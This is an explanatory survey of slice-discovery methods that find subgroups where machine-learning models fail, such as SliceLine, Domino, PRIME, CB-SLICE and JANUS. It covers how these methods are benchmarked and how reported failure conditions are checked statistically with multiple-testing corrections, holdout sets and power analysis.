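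The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. In the stop-sign example, the error rate on rainy nights is six times the average, and the slice holds 80 of the 1,000 photographs, so its score is $5\alpha - 11.5(1-\alpha)$. This is positive only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.7. Sagadeeva and Boehm call the two terms balanced at $\alpha = 0.5$, but at that setting the formula reduces to

$$sc(S) = \frac{n}{2|S|}\,\big(\text{share of all errors in } S - 1\big)$$

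A slice can't contain more than all of the errors, so no slice can score above zero. A user who kept the value of 0.5 in the algorithm's published listing would get no slices.

SliceLine avoids checking most combinations by pruning. Adding a condition to a slice can never add examples or errors, although it can raise or lower the error *rate*. "Night, rain and highway" therefore has at most as many examples as the smallest of "night and rain," "night and highway" and "rain and highway," and its total error is limited in the same way. From these limits, SliceLine calculates the highest score that the slice, or any narrower slice within it, could reach. It discards them all if they would be too small, could not score above zero, or could not beat the $K$ best slices so far. If the test had only 20 foggy photographs and that was too few, for instance, SliceLine would never check fog at night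 or fog on highways. Pruning removes only slices that can't qualify, so SliceLine is certain to find the $K$ best, which Slice Finder does not guarantee.

Both programs return conditions that anyone can read and apply to new cases. However, they need a table to search, and the table holds only what someone thought to record.

### Clustering by similarity and error

When there is no table, a program can group examples by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists. Spotlight, an early method, searches the failing model's embeddings for dense regions where the loss is high.

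*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses embeddings from a separate network, trained on images and text together, to find these groups. The paper gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Such models have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients without one. A search over recorded attributes can't find this group if the hospital's records don't note which X-rays show a drain.

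Domino embeds each image, sorts the images into groups, and then looks for a text whose embedding is close to that of the group. The middle step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $K$ overlapping groups. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write out the quantity that the program maximizes:

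$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(S_j)\,P(u_i \mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. $P(S_j)$ is the share of all examples that belong to group $j$. The other factors measure how typical the example's embedding, label and prediction are of that group. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the embeddings count, and each group contains images with similar embeddings. A larger $\gamma$ favors groups whose members also share a label and a prediction, such as stop signs that the detector classified as empty road. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10.

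*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which uses the failing model's own embeddings. For each class, it compresses each embedding to two numbers and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then clusters these points and ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. Clustering is usually easier with few dimensions, and an engineer can look at a two-dimensional map directly.

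All three methods output a set of examples, and there may be no phrase that describes it. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) examined how well distance between embeddings reflects the attributes people notice, using celebrity portraits labeled with 40 attributes each. Two portraits that shared at least five attributes still had a 34% chance of being farther apart than two random portraits. If shared attributes made no difference, the chance would be 50%. Automatic descriptions can also be poor. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) cite the example "a photo of setup by banana" in *HiBug2*. People who look at a group and describe it can also get it wrong.

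A cluster's error rate can also be misleading. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, the user sees a group of these images on which the model is always wrong. The error rate becomes meaningful only when someone describes the group and counts all the examples that fit the description.

### Starting from concepts that people can read

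Other methods first choose a set of features and then use them to look for errors. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, use features from a network trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input, because people can recognize such features more easily. To interpret a feature, an engineer looks at the images that activate it most, heat maps of where it responds, and versions of the images that exaggerate it. The heat maps here help the engineer name a feature that recurs across many images.

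The method, Barlow, then builds a failure tree for each class. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model fails and trains a decision tree at most three levels deep to separate failures from successes. A branch becomes a rule if its error rate is far enough above the class average and it covers a large enough share of the class's errors. One such tree was built for an image-recognition model that misclassified 30.9% of purses. In the branch with low values for a feature that seemed to represent a buckle, the error rate was 41.8%. This branch contained 64% of the errors, and its lift works out to about 21 percentage points.

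A buckle is a real part of many purses, so it isn't a spurious cue, but the model relies on it too heavily. A person still has to distinguish spurious cues from real features that the model overuses. Singla and colleagues intend the rules to guide engineers, not to predict failures, and they derived them from the model's training images, which were more plentiful than the validation images. Error rates on new images could differ.

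PRIME describes images in words before it looks for failures. A tagging model labels each image with terms such as "snow," "grass" or "hanging," and PRIME drops the rare ones. For each class, it then checks every combination of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure condition if enough images carry all its tags, if accuracy on those images is far below the class average, and if removing any one tag would raise accuracy by a set amount. In most of the experiments, that amount was at least 10 percentage points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

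On a dataset of 88,400 animal photographs, this search took under five minutes and returned 132 failure conditions. One of them concerned apes. The model's accuracy fell from 86.2% for all apes to 41.9% for images with the tags "black," "hang" and "branch." Rezaei and colleagues then applied the same tags to images that the search had not used:

| Tags on the image | Accuracy on unseen images of apes |
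|---|---|
| One of the three | 69% to 73% |
| Two of the three | 55% to 56% |
| All three | 41% |

This nearly meets the test for a failure condition, because the description alone was enough to find new images on which the model did badly. Tags can still be ambiguous, since "white" may describe the animal or something behind it. The tagger is also less reliable in specialized fields such as medicine.

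HiBug2 uses a multimodal language model to propose the attributes. Chen and colleagues found that earlier methods concentrated on the main object, so they also request attributes of the background and of the image as a whole, such as lighting. They show the language model pairs of images and ask what distinguishes them, and also ask what might make the task difficult. The program then fixes a list of possible tags for each attribute, tags every image, and searches the combinations of tags. Like SliceLine, it prunes slices by size, but its minimum is only ten examples. It also removes any slice on which the model being tested does better than on the broader slice that contains it. The search ran 510 times as fast as a naive one.

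All of these vocabularies describe the images, and the failing model may not use any of the concepts in them. CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in *CB-SLICE* (2026), removes this gap by working only on concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background," and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. This makes it possible to overwrite one concept and see what happens to the label. For each misclassified example, CB-SLICE scores concept $i$ by

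$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the original output, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the outputs after setting the concept to absent or present. $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The program keeps the concepts with the highest scores and clusters the errors by them. To explain a cluster, it finds the concepts that would do most to move its members into another cluster if someone overwrote them.

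Grouping errors can correct a plausible diagnosis of why a model fails. The Waterbirds dataset pairs most land birds with land backgrounds and most water birds with water. The concept bottleneck model correctly classified about 80% of land birds over water, even though a model trained on this dataset might be expected to misclassify them. In one cluster of errors, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size," a concept that belongs to water birds about 94% of the time in this dataset.

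CB-SLICE clusters only the errors, so a cluster alone doesn't give an error rate, just as NHTSA's nine crashes alone don't give a crash rate. The method also needs concept labels for training, and most deployed models are not concept bottleneck models.

### Scoring the methods against planted weak spots

To test a method, researchers need models whose weak spots they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings from photographs, X-rays and brain-wave recordings. They planted weak spots by making one kind of example rare in training, making a spurious cue correlate with the label, or giving some examples wrong labels. They used a trained model only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted weak spot than elsewhere. They also simulated the predictions of models with no other weak spots.

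They scored each method by precision at 10. A method ranks the examples in each group by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that come from the planted slice. If there are $m$ planted slices $S_i$, the usual version matches each to the discovered group $\hat S_j$ that fits it best and takes the average:

$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \frac{|\,\text{top 10 of } \hat S_j \cap S_i\,|}{10}$$

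Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of the settings. The measure of identification is generous because it ignores everything after the tenth example and uses the correct answer to choose the best group. An engineer with 20 groups would not know which one to look at.

Plumb and colleagues wanted to measure false alarms too, which requires knowing every weak spot. In their benchmark, SpotCheck, the images show simple arrangements of colored shapes, and the model must decide whether there is a square. To plant a weak spot, they mislabel all training images that have a certain combination of features. Accuracy was close to zero on these combinations and about 99% on everything else, so there was little room for other weak spots.

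A discovered group belongs to a weak spot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that weak spot. A method has found a weak spot if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of the weak spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of weak spots that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of the method's groups that belong to no weak spot. Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 SpotCheck models, each with one to three weak spots. They then ran the methods on models trained on real photographs, for which they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

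| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the more lenient thresholds, every method did much worse on photographs. A false discovery rate for photographs is impossible to calculate because a group that matches no planted weak spot may be a real weak spot that nobody knew about. The low false discovery rates on SpotCheck leave out models for which a method found nothing.

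When a model had more weak spots, all four methods found a smaller share of them, often because they merged several into one group. Most of the methods also had more trouble with narrow weak spots than with broad ones. These results are discouraging for examining deployed models, which probably have many weak spots, some of them narrow. It is unclear how closely weak spots created by deliberate mislabeling resemble those that arise naturally.

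### The current comparison

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four image datasets with known weak spots. They measured precision at 10 and the share of the whole matched group that came from the planted slice. The table gives both figures, in that order, for concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts before the labels. GEORGE clusters each class in a compressed version of the model's embeddings, and K-means clusters by similarity without using the errors.

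| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
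| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

Precision at 10 doesn't measure the rest of the group. On Waterbirds, Domino's precision at 10 was nearly as high as CB-SLICE's, but only 17% of the whole group Domino found came from the planted slice. An engineer who looked past the first page would have seen mostly images from outside that slice.

CB-SLICE had an important advantage, however, because the list of concepts in all four datasets included the attributes that defined the planted weak spots, such as the background in Waterbirds or the color red in MNIST-Sum. The comparison therefore shows how well CB-SLICE works when someone has already labeled the relevant concept, which may not be the case when the weak spot is unknown.

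The scores of the other methods also vary widely between studies. Spotlight found 79% of the weak spots in SpotCheck and almost none here. Domino's precision at 10 on Waterbirds is 0.72 in this table, 0.53 when Konforti and colleagues ran it on an ordinary network, and 1.00 in *GH-ESD* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. To avoid giving away the weak spots, Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare, which may be one reason for the difference. With differences this large, a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence about how a method will do on another model.

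### Object detection

GH-ESD looks for failures in single objects and regions rather than whole images. A photograph of a street can contain a dozen cars, of which a detector misses one. Marking the whole image as a failure would group the missed car with those the detector found, making it harder to see what missed cars have in common. A language model generates hypotheses about what makes the task hard, such as "bicycle at night," and a vision-language model generates more by describing regions of sample images. The vision-language model then scores how well each region fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

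Its test for this is somewhat lenient, because it is based on the steepest stretch of the relationship and could accept a hypothesis even if errors are flat elsewhere. A stricter version using rank correlations did about equally well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images and the errors of five existing models. Three researchers defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects), and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also needed far fewer candidates. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses as matching a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. Some conditions are hard to express in tags.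 For example, "bicycle" and "occluded" don't specify that a person is in front of the bicycle.

These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every wrong output outside the defined slices with the correct answer. Real detectors also make scattered errors, which make the slices harder to find. In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person," and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it to only 28.6.

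### X-rays

Liu and colleagues extended Domino to chest X-rays by adding the radiologist's report and the image's metadata to the embedding. They planted three kinds of weak spot, trained 100 classifiers for each, and tested every classifier on 300 images, including 60 from the weak spot. The table shows the average precision at 10 for some of the combinations. The last row shows the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute, which is what an auditor would get by looking at errors without a search.

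| Information in the embedding | Spurious cue (medical devices) | Rare in training (side view) | Wrong labels (frontal view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| No search | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata worked best for the side view because it records the direction from which each X-ray was taken. With wrong labels, searching images was no better than looking at all the errors, and more than half of the metadata-only searches returned no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of affected images, and the scores improved when they raised the share of affected images from 20% to 30%. An auditor can't rely on having that large a share, since a weak spot may well make up 1% of the test data or less.

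### Language models that reason

When a language model solves problems step by step, its failures may depend more on a problem's structure than on its wording. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses a language model to sort problems into groups with similar structure. It compares wrong solutions with reference solutions and summarizes where they diverge as a short list of failure modes, such as "overlooking constraints."

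The program then runs a counterfactual experiment. It inserts a failure mode into problems the model had solved, removes it from problems the model had got wrong, and measures how often the model now answers correctly. Yang does this for combinations of five modes and divides the effect among them using Shapley values, as SHAP does for input features. Calculating areas had the largest value (0.37) in a group of prealgebra problems, and updating a variable unconditionally had the largest (0.27) in a group of coding problems with loops.

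This goes further than most of the image methods, which show only that a condition and the errors occur together. When Yang repeated the analysis on samples of 40 problems, the lists of modes overlapped well, but their ranking was unstable, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.44. Some modes, such as "logical consistency errors," describe the mistake itself, so they help diagnose failures but not predict them.

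### Conditions that a search cannot find

If the 1,000 stop-sign photographs include no snow, no method will find that the detector fails in snow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage and bias of the test data limit all slice discovery. A search that finds no failing groups is therefore evidence only about conditions with enough examples in the test data.

The search must also be able to represent the condition that the failures share. Suppose the detector's misses on rainy nights all come from one car with a badly aimed camera. If the table has no column for the car, Slice Finder and SliceLine can report only "night and rain." A tagger is unlikely to have a tag for the camera's aim, and an embedding will separate these photographs only if the network that computes it responds to the difference. In SpotCheck, all four methods were less likely to find a weak spot if its definition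 included whether the square was above the middle of the image.

Two of the methods are meant to find failures beyond the test set. Rezaei and colleagues turned PRIME's tags into captions and generated 50 images from each, which lets an engineer test a combination of tags that is scarce in the data. HiBug2 substitutes tags to predict error slices that the validation set lacks, and performance on some of these fell by up to 64.6%. That figure is the largest drop, so it doesn't show how many of the predictions were right.

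GH-ESD can use a language model's general knowledge to generate hypotheses that nobody has recorded, but it needs images to test them. One hypothesis was that detectors fail on cars behind dense trees, but the benchmark contained too few such cars to check.

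## Checking that a reported failure condition is real

When a slice-discovery program returns a group of examples, someone has to describe what they have in common. The reported failure condition is real only if the model also does worse on other examples that fit the description. A reported condition can be false because the person described a category on which the model does no worse than elsewhere, or because the group stood out by chance among the thousands the program checked.

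### What people conclude from a slice

Researchers have often judged slices by whether their images seem to have something in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether people who look at slices can correctly describe where the model fails. They trained a network to recognize objects in everyday photographs, then made 60 slices, 12 for each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For each object, four slices came from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, which both cluster images by similarity and error, and the other four were random samples of misclassified images.

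Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, a student looked at 20 images, wrote down one group on which the model seemed to do worse, such as "broccoli on pizza," and marked the images that fit the description.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the 180 descriptions against a wider sample of images. A program ranked the test images by how well they fit each description, and the researchers kept up to 40 images per description that actually matched. For 136 descriptions, they found at least 15 matching images, which they considered enough for an estimate. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

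| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

For both Domino and PlaneSpot, significantly more images fit the description than for random errors, but only Domino significantly increased the share of correct descriptions. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong, as were about half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

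A slice's coherence, measured by how many of its images fit the description, was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. All three students wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these slices, and for 30% they wrote three different ones. Two auditors who each ask a different person to describe the same slice may therefore get different failure conditions.

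The percentages depend on how the researchers collected and compared the test images. For example, the network recognized broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical broccoli images but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. Across three ways of collecting and comparing images, the overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68%, and Domino's share ranged from 53% to 89%. Domino came first and random errors last each time, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures. The study also doesn't show how specialists would do with images from their own field, such as radiologists with X-rays.

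Some later tools have not been checked this way. Chen and colleagues asked people whether they preferred HiBug2 or its predecessor, using criteria that included whether the images in a slice shared the stated attributes and whether those attributes matched where participants expected a model to fail. A plausible but false description can do well on both criteria.

### Why a group of errors is a poor sample

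A coherent slice can mislead people because the program selects images partly by whether the model got them wrong. Johnson and colleagues suspect that programs therefore return the failures within a category even when the model does well on the category as a whole, as in the example of the zebras with people.

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 stop-sign photographs have trees in the background, and so do 70 of the 100 misses. The detector then misses 10% of the signs with trees and 10% of those without, so trees make no difference. But a program could easily return 20 missed signs that all have trees behind them. Every image would fit the description "trees in the background," and it would still be false as a failure condition. The error rate among photographs with trees is

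$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{trees}) = \frac{P(\text{trees} \mid \text{miss})\,P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{trees})} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7} = 0.1$$

A slice made up of errors gives the engineer some information about the first factor, how common trees are among the misses, but none about the denominator, how common trees are among all photographs.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with automatic descriptions. They ran Domino on a strong image classifier for six objects, such as brooms and lemons, and used two programs to describe the slices. They threw out descriptions that were nonsense or left out the object, which made up 62% of one program's descriptions and 33% of the other's. They then collected new images from the web that fit the remaining descriptions. The classifier failed on 9% and 7% of these images, compared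 with 11% of the images in the original validation set. The description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" made sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

People did better when they could test their ideas as they went. A tool called AdaVision lets users try a description on new images, see how the classifier does, and refine the description. The classifier failed on 28% of new images that fit their descriptions. This comparison favors AdaVision, because its users had searched the same web collection that supplied the test images, but the failure rate was still 23% on images from a Google search.

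These results are less favorable to Domino than the 73% in the student study. But the students described the slices themselves, and their network made far more errors, so there were more real weak spots to find.

Checking a description of when a model fails requires counting all the examples that fit it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats automatic slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and presents a program that tries to find all of these examples, including those the model got right.

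### The strongest of many patterns

A complete count doesn't rule out coincidence. For example, the detector missed all four photographs of signs with stickers. If we draw four of the 1,000 photographs at random, the chance that all four are misses is about 1 in 10,000. The four misses would therefore be strong evidence if an engineer had suspected stickers beforehand. But a program that checks 50,000 groups of four should find about five in which all four are misses by luck.

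Statisticians usually express this kind of evidence as a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the property had nothing to do with the errors. A common rule is to accept any pattern with a p-value below 0.05, which lets through about one in 20 meaningless patterns. An auditor testing many candidates therefore needs a stricter rule. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes two standards. The familywise error rate is the probability of accepting at least one false pattern. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false patterns among those accepted. This looser standard suits exploratory work in which a few false leads do little harm.

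The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise error rate by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. For a table with 60 million possible groups, a pattern would need a p-value below one in a billion. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, under certain conditions on how the tests are related. It ranks the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

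$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ candidate patterns by p-value, smallest first, and accepts the first $r$, where $r$ is the largest rank whose p-value is at most $rq/m$ and $q$ is the false discovery rate the auditor will tolerate. Some slice-discovery programs have a correction for multiple testing built in. Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, uses alpha-investing, which starts with a limited allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. The method benefits from testing the slices that are more likely to be real problems first.

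A correction for multiple tests works only if it counts every group the auditor considered. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, warns against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. The usual protection is a holdout set. *SubROC* (2025) describes a program that searches for groups in one half of the data and tests them on the other. The program compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of groups it tests.

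Developers and certifiers should guard against different mistakes. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider falsely certifying a group worse than falsely flagging one, and they use a different guarantee for each. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was more than five percentage points above average. Their method keeps the expected proportion of flags that are false to at most 10%.

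Cherian and Candès certify groups by computing limits on the model's performance that hold for all groups at once with 95% confidence. In an artificial example with 1,275 overlapping groups, a model produced ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time on average. They could certify that the ranges contained the true value at least 83.0% of the time for wide groups and 80.2% for groups half as wide. The guarantee was weaker for the narrower groups because they contained fewer examples.

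### Comparing real patterns with shuffled ones

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies these ideas to language models with a procedure called JANUS. JANUS takes a list of yes-or-no properties, called descriptors, and reports those associated with errors. The auditor has to fix the rule for choosing and defining the descriptors before looking at the errors.

1. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
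2. Calculate each descriptor's lift on the discovery set.
3. Make decoys by taking descriptors and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the examples. The groups stay the same size, but any connection with the errors is now accidental.
4. Use the decoys' lifts to set a threshold, and keep the descriptors whose lifts reach it.
5. Calculate the lifts of these descriptors again on the holdout set. Report a descriptor if both groups have enough examples, the lift has the same sign as before, and it is at least 10 percentage points.

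For the fourth step, let $L$ be the number of descriptors and $K$ the number of decoys. At a threshold $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ be the number of descriptors with a lift of at least $\tau$ in either direction, and $D(\tau)$ the number of such decoys. JANUS estimates the share of false discoveries as

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

For a given threshold, JANUS estimates how many descriptors would pass by chance and divides that by the number that did pass. It uses the lowest threshold at which this ratio is 10% or less.

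Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had designed. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. The model could look up a project's code directly in half the questions, but needed three lookups in the rest, from project to vendor, vendor to subsidiary, and subsidiary to code. It got 58 questions wrong. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the direct ones, a lift of 57.5 points.

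There were ten descriptors and 200 decoys, so each decoy that reached the threshold added 10/200, or 0.05, to the estimated number of false discoveries. Six descriptors reached the threshold of about 25 points, so the rule allowed at most 12 decoys to reach it, since 12 × 0.05 / 6 = 0.10. All six then passed the holdout check.

| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift, discovery set | Lift, holdout set |
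|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six involve a long chain, so they are closer to one finding than to five. Long chains in flattened tables have a lower error rate than long chains overall, so there is no sign that flattening made them harder. In one recorded error, the model returned the vendor's code, which it would have found after the first lookup. The long chain was the most stable finding. In another set of 200 random splits of the same data, JANUS confirmed it in all 200 and confirmed the finding about needed rows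 near the end in 144.

### Two benchmarks with no confirmed patterns

The designed questions show that JANUS can find a large planted effect. Repantis and colleagues also used it on samples from two public benchmarks, where nobody knew what to expect. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 66 of 150 wrong (44%). LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the model got 59 of 115 wrong (51%).

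SliceLine, which searches combinations of recorded attributes, returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed none of the seven descriptors it tested on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2. This doesn't refute SliceLine's groups, because JANUS tested single properties on these benchmarks and SliceLine returned combinations of them. One group, for example, consisted of questions that had few named entities, were about shorter texts, and shared many words with those texts. A 93% error rate in a combination selected from many is a reason to test that combination on new questions.

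A separate analysis of the LongBench v2 data shows how much searching through many descriptors can exaggerate an effect. Of 34 descriptors, 20 had lifts of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but only one, a high density of named entities, had a larger lift than 95% of the decoys. Questions with many named entities for their length had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but the difference was 5 points on the holdout set. The descriptor's p-value of 0.008 would have looked convincing on its own, but it rose to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 34 tests.

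Standard methods did as well as JANUS or better. With $q$ set to 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six descriptors on the designed questions and none on the benchmarks. To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern found was false. On the LongBench v2 data, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of the runs, while Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check did so in 1.4%.

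JANUS gave more false alarms partly because it used only 100 decoys for 41 descriptors. If all 141 were meaningless and unrelated to each other, one of the 41 descriptors would have the largest lift 29% of the time and would pass the first stage because no decoy matched it. The measured rate at that stage was 23%. With 1,000 decoys, false confirmations fell to 3.7%. Decoys are easy to explain to people without statistical training, but an auditor with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties can calculate exact p-values and has little reason to use decoys.

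### How many examples an audit needs

A check may confirm nothing because it has too little data. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Repantis and colleagues measured it by simulating audits the same size as theirs, in which one property raised the error rate by a known amount from a baseline of 40%.

| Audit | Power for a lift of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Lift needed for 80% power |
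|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed questions (160) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue (150) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

The model could therefore have an error rate of 40% on one kind of LongBench v2 question and 70% on another, and an audit of this size would probably miss the difference. The simulation also made detection easier, because each property was present in about half of the examples, and real failure conditions are often rarer.

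Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the size of the holdout set:

$$n_h \gtrsim \frac{z^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the true lift, $c$ is the smallest lift that the auditor will report, $p_0$ is the error rate outside the slice, and $\pi$ is the slice's share of the examples. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, $z$ is 0.84. With $c$ at 10 points and $p_0$ at 40%, the formula gives these sizes:

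| Slice's share of the examples | True lift of 20 points | True lift of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 276 |
| 8% | 231 | 950 |
| 1% | 1,717 | 7,080 |

These figures cover only the holdout check, and the approximation is rough when a slice has few examples. The discovery stage can require a much larger lift. With 80 holdout examples split evenly, the formula gives an 80% chance of passing at a true lift of about 19 points, but the full procedure needed a lift of 36 points for the same chance. A condition with a true lift of exactly 10 points passes the holdout check only about half the time, however large the sample, so the auditor has to choose $c$ well below the smallest difference that matters.

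Checking a rare group by random sampling takes many cases. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) points out that if a group makes up 1% of cases, a random sample has to be 100 times as large as the number of examples needed from that group.

A good overall result gives little reassurance about such a group. Suppose a certifier requires the stop-sign detector to miss fewer than 8% of signs, in a city where rainy nights account for 4% of the driving. The detector misses 60% of the signs on rainy nights but would still pass, because it would miss only about 7.8% overall. Collecting extra photographs from rainy nights is much cheaper than enlarging the whole sample, but the certifier must suspect rainy nights in advance.

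The more properties a failure condition combines, the fewer examples meet it, and soon there are too few to test. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies a different problem, equally good clinical models that disagree about the same patient, but its data had the same shortage. They gave adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one trait, 31% of groups defined by two and none of those defined by three. Power also depends on the choice of test. In simulations with 500 examples, *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) found that one test kept high power when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample, while another had low power whatever the group's size.

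An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that the printed result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the groups were too small. An auditor can help readers tell these cases apart by listing each property tested and the smallest lift the audit would probably have detected for it.

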